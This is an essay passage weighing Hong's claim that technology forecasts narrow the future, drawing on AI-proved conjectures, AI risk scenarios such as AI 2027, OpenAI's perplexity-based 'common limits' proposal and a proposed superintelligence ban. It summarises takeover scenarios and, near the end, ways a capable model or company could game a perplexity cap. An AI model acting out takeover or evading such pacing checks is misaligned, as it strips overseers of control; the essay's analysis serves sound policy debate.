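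Inference from faces is the example that best supports Hong. His article mentioned software that would detect sexuality, and his thread mentioned software that would detect liars. It is easy to check whether a robotaxi reached the address, but scoring a lie detector requires knowing who was lying, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. Hong (2024) similarly argues that nobody has managed to define criminal risk robustly enough to predict it.

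Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation. Hong had argued that promises about the near future partly shield products from moral judgement, but legislators rejected this application without waiting for proof of whether it could work. The Act does allow lie detectors for police and border officials under certain conditions, classing them as high-risk.

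### Proofs that need no audience

The strongest evidence against endless deferral comes from mathematics. In early November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that the start-up Physical Superintelligence ran the system on an unreleased Anthropic model, which found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof-checking program Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through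 and understood it.

A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

These results do not fit easily with Hong's account of generative AI as a machine for producing plausible output. Lean checks every step of a proof, however persuasively it is written or presented. In both cases, AI proved a statement that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

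Still, the proofs partly support Hong. They are correct whether or not the model "really" understood them, so in this field at least, the realness question didn't matter, as he said. Mathematics is also unusual in that answers can be checked so strictly and easily. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini cite on the sceptical side, argued in 2024 that AI won't outperform people at tasks where good information on the desired outcome is lacking, because it then learns mostly from what people do. A manager who receives an AI-written market analysis has no equivalent of Lean to check it with, and may well judge it by how convincing it sounds.

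### What has to change

The claim that promised capabilities keep receding is therefore false in important cases. Hong also claims that social arrangements stay the same while the machines change, and more proofs or driverless taxi rides could not refute that. The futurist Madeline Ashby quotes his statement that technofutures "preach revolutionary change while practicing a politics of inertia". Her own list of bland, mass-produced futures includes driverless cars in a world without dirt, illness, poverty or protest.

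Robotaxis show that this claim is hard to make precise, because whether they count as inertia depends on whose position one considers. Passengers still pay a company for a ride on the same roads, but driverless cars could change almost everything for taxi drivers. Residents may notice the traffic, since 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. Hong would probably look at who owns the cars.

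McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. This suggests that the financial benefits were not spreading to more firms, despite the talk of transformation. The figure doesn't measure how large the effects were at those companies, and it shows very little about social relations. A publisher might halve what it pays illustrators, pass the saving on to its customers and report no change in profit. Every company in the survey could also become more profitable without any change in who gives the orders.

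We can learn more about performativity from finance. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Share prices depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

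Hong wrote of borrowing plausibility from the future, and here companies are borrowing money on the expectation of future profits. The data centres they build will stand whether or not the forecasts are right, and money committed to them can't be used for anything else. This is decent evidence of how forecasts might foreclose other possibilities. The warning is not evidence that the expected profits won't come, or that society has stayed the same. Debt also differs from the promises Hong had in mind because it has a repayment date, which a company can't postpone as easily as a predicted breakthrough.

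Better evidence for the second claim would concern people's lives more directly. It could show what illustrators earn per commission before and after their clients adopt image generators, or who can overrule a scheduling system. Hong (2024) predicts a large change of this kind, a fall in the social value of creative work. So by "sameness" he must mean that change keeps favouring those who already have power, not that nothing happens to people. Researchers could test whether it does.

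### What would count against the thesis

Hong says that technofutures become more entrenched the longer they go unfulfilled. If a fulfilled prediction also strengthens them, by making the next promise more believable, it is hard to see what could weaken them. In the Hendrix interview, the political scientist Jascha Bareis remarks that critics add to hype too, because they draw attention to the claims they attack. If success, failure, enthusiasm and criticism all have the same effect, the theory fits every possible history and can't explain why one happened rather than another.

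The best reply is that Hong's thesis concerns what predictions do, so a refutation should examine their effects rather than their accuracy. Opposite outcomes can have the same effect. A lottery can attract players by advertising its winners, and some losers also keep buying tickets because they have already spent so much. But a researcher could still find a town where people lost and stopped playing. Similarly, it would count against Hong's thesis if investors and governments moved their money elsewhere after predictions missed their dates and stayed away, or if a widely shared technofuture led public bodies to consider more options than before. The AI winters come close to the first case, though the money did return.

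The comparison with insulin suggests a more systematic test. If vagueness protects a technofuture, funding should recover faster after a missed date when the promise was broad than when it was narrow. Researchers could check this by collecting the dates and budgets. If funding recovered equally fast in both cases, the cosmogram would lose most of its value as an explanation, though it might still describe what some people believe.

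This reply has a drawback for Hong, because it replaces one sweeping claim about closure with several smaller ones that could fail separately. The European ban already counts against a strong version of the claim that promises shield products from moral scrutiny. The kind of fall in AI shares that worries the Bank of England would test another. In *Future Fatigue*, Salvaggio (2025) expects that markets may collapse while the ideology behind AI hype stays "stubbornly entrenched". Hong's account would look strong if ministries kept planning around AI after a crash, and weak if they dropped those plans and spent the money on teachers and nurses.

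## Forecasts of AI risk, 2022 to 2026

In the passages of the 2022 article that commentators have quoted, Hong writes about promises. Bill Benzon extended the argument to threats in *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future*, posted on 8 September 2022, where he applied it to people who study existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe). He wrote that a prediction of doom isn't optimistic, but it does affirm "the power and potency of the technology".

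Benzon also suggested that doom might unite people more easily than progress does, because everyone can agree that they don't want humanity to die out, while people who expect AI to transform society would struggle to agree on how it should do so. Hong had described a picture of the future that people share without settling the details, but the idea that extinction makes it easier to share is Benzon's own.

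In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, gathered signatures for a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's *AI going rogue?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who signed it or a similar open letter that year. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. There was much less agreement on remedies, and California's governor vetoed a bill, co-drafted by the same nonprofit, that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm.

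Benzon calls apocalypse the most absolute foreclosure in the title of a post. That is true of an actual apocalypse, but a warning about one may have the opposite effect, because people who agree to avoid one outcome can still choose among all the others.

### Two clocks

Hong wrote about doom himself in *Clock*, a short piece of fiction that Mattering Press published in 2026. Its narrator looks back from the mid-2030s at the 10,000 Year Clock, which is still unfinished half a century after its conception. Jeff Bezos, who funded the start of construction with $42 million, has become more interested in escaping death. The start-ups that equipped rich people's survival bunkers have vanished, and the bunkers are breaking down.

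The clock's makers reasoned that future people will outnumber the living, so serving future people's needs does the greatest good. The narrator calls this a "parlour trick" and links it to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks. In the story, longtermism was a brief alliance in the 2020s between utilitarian philosophers and technology billionaires. The billionaires wanted a justification for rebuilding civilisation under an elite like themselves, and they later found other sources of legitimacy.

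Then part of the same elite announces a Doomsday Clock for AI, modelled on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' clock for nuclear war. The AI clock's backers are also funding and building the biggest AI projects. The narrator concludes that utopia and dystopia are "identical twins", since both depend on a commitment to predicting and managing a supposedly inevitable course of technology, and "imagining cheerful outcomes is optional".

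The narrator also mentions that AI development has plateaued, but this is part of the fiction. In November 2026, Raschka (2026) welcomed new figures from OpenAI in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as evidence that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was still improving.

The imagined clock is fair satire of company leaders such as Altman, who signed a warning about extinction while running one of the companies most likely to build what he warned about. But the satire fits badly with people who gave up positions in the industry because of their fears, or who want governments to stop the research.

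Longtermism also matters less to the current debate than the story implies. Bareis and colleagues define it as the belief that all possible future people are worth more than those now alive. Longtermists more often argue that a future life counts as much as a present one and that there could be an enormous number of future people. But someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 can worry about it without holding either view, because the victims would be people alive today.

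### Studies of risk rhetoric

Bareis and colleagues wanted to know what makes futures of uncontrollable AI seem plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and reading abstracts they had 110 articles, and after closer reading they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers in English. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

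Many of the papers give dates or probabilities. Several cite a survey in which experts on average put the chance of human-level AI by 2061 at 50 percent. One philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make their authors seem objective and expert, and that anyone who claims to cut a risk by some percentage is also implicitly demanding action. Their argument is a specific version of Hong's point about borrowed legitimacy.

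Most strikingly, they found that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, money, institutions or political conditions on which any future AI depends. The papers mostly treat AI as a lone agent whose abilities keep rising. One of the few exceptions is the philosopher David Thorstad, who points to physical limits on hardware and diminishing returns to research.

The review is a careful reading of a fairly narrow body of work. It excludes blogs, books and commentaries, though it acknowledges that they dominate the debate, and its search ended before the most influential forecasts of 2025 and 2026 appeared. It describes tendencies without counting how many of the 81 papers show each one, and it doesn't study whether readers changed their minds. It also makes the odd claim that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the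 centre of American policy, although Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of that agenda.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with one text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms to marginalised communities. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in that future, how much people can still change it, and how the text portrays science.

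They found that all three present a narrowed future. MIRI foresees catastrophe unless governments create an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects prosperity only through free markets and new technology. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities take power over research. The finding about DAIR suggests that criticism can also narrow the future, which should make critics of technofutures, including Hong, uncomfortable.

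Oldenburg and Papyshev stretch the word "determinism" when they apply it to conditional claims such as "this will happen unless we act." A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or expect lung disease isn't denying the patient a choice. Such a warning narrows people's choices when its author allows only one remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot, and a single text can't represent a whole movement. They also leave open how these ideas reach policymakers.

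### The forecasters' replies

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the scenario that most needs this kind of scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including Vance.

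Some critics objected that a story which makes a race look unavoidable helps to bring it about. *AI 2027* had anticipated this objection in a footnote, which is quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong. In the footnote, the authors deny hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". They present the scenario as a warning, which is supposed to prevent what it predicts. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but one official might finish the scenario determined to slow AI down and another determined to win the race.

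A choice between extinction and rule by a few also leaves little of the future open. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as "a wish list" rather than another prediction. In this plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe and spreading its power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can slow its development but can't prevent it. The plan makes a policy of deferral, which Hong sees as the usual fate of technological promises. It gives people much more say over when and how superintelligence arrives than over whether it does.

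The forecasters also reply that their estimates come with dates and probabilities and are open to correction, and their record supports this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. The best score on one coding test was 74.5 percent, below the 85 percent they had predicted, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. They also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error.

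Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers was late 2029. In April he brought it forward to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group called its earlier method "serviceable" but said it had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November the group forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

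The November change was based on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Three months earlier, an acceleration of that size had less than a 4 percent chance even under the group's most aggressive model. Deferral can't explain this record, because the events that surprised the forecasters came too early. The forecasters also track computing power, revenue and company valuations, which are mostly absent from the academic papers in the review.

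Forecasters who constantly revise their estimates can avoid taking full responsibility for the old ones. Grading past versions is the remedy, although here the forecasters graded themselves. A deeper problem is that the 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies do slow down and nothing terrible happens, the same evidence will fit both the believers' claim that the warning worked and the sceptics' claim that there was never any danger.

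Informed people also disagree about the dates. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

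These differences matter for policy, since a government with fourteen years to prepare has more options than one with two. Hong could still answer that Patel and Erdil are arguing about when a single technofuture will arrive.

In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of futurist thinking, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) defends the study of existential risk on more basic grounds. Ćirković argues that no future of any kind is possible unless people manage such risks successfully. Because extinction ends all further choices, anyone who values an open future has a reason to want somebody working on the risks that could permanently end it.

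This defends the field but not any particular forecast, and Ćirković calls much of the fear of AI "unsupported nonsense". He points out that new forms of life need not destroy older ones, since bacteria still thrive billions of years after more complex cells evolved. But the usual argument for concern is that machines could pursue goals harmful to people, which doesn't depend on a law of evolutionary replacement, so his reply doesn't address it.

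Ćirković's basic point exposes a limit in Hong's approach. Hong asks what forecasts do for the people who make them, which can explain why a claim spreads but can't show that it is false. A company that sells flood insurance profits from fear of floods, but floods still happen. Judging a forecast of danger requires examining its evidence as well as its uses.

### One forecast in detail

A post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes it possible to do both. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Testers take text the model hasn't seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

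log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.76 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among e^0.76, or about 2.1, equally likely tokens. Pachocki reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki combines Hong's two senses of "prediction" by using how well a model predicts text to forecast the course of technology.

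OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when scores reach 0.68 to 0.7, though he writes that he doesn't know what they will be. By extrapolation, a developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months at the new rate, or about three years at the old one. The timing therefore depends almost entirely on whether the new rate continues.

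The steep stretch of the curve would be temporary if, as a LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The same post notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years before, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The score can therefore barely change while the models become much more useful. It also seems possible for the score to improve sharply without a similar jump in capability, since Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices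 of capability don't show the break in trend.

Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. The headline of Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in India's Free Press Journal, omits the hedge and ends with "Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027".

The forecast is meant to justify restraint. Pachocki proposes "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. A company that says transformative machines are close may also attract investors, and one post can serve both purposes. But publishing the figures had a disadvantage for OpenAI, since it showed competitors where the company stood.

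The measure could fail as a limit in several ways. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own curve and pointing out that the score does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated from openly available models that capabilities at a fixed score still rise 52 percent as fast as at the frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its score.

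Companies could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that someone could steal these methods or use them all at once if the limit lapsed. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme.

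Hong's "epistemic black market" doesn't describe this exchange well, because OpenAI published numbers, outsiders criticized them within days, and a rival released its own. His question about power is more useful, since the test data are OpenAI's own code and nobody outside the company can rerun the test. Pachocki also leaves the promise to the developers and, as Larsen and colleagues note, names nobody to judge whether they keep it.

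### The proposed ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that this ban would cover existing systems.

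The bill hasn't become law, and its sponsors have other worries about AI besides extinction. Still, it clearly contradicts the idea that forecasts of powerful AI only narrow what people can consider. Nobody has yet built the superintelligence it would prohibit, so lawmakers know of it through forecasts, including those of companies that hope to build it. They have used these forecasts to ask whether anyone should build it. *AI 2040* left that option out. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.
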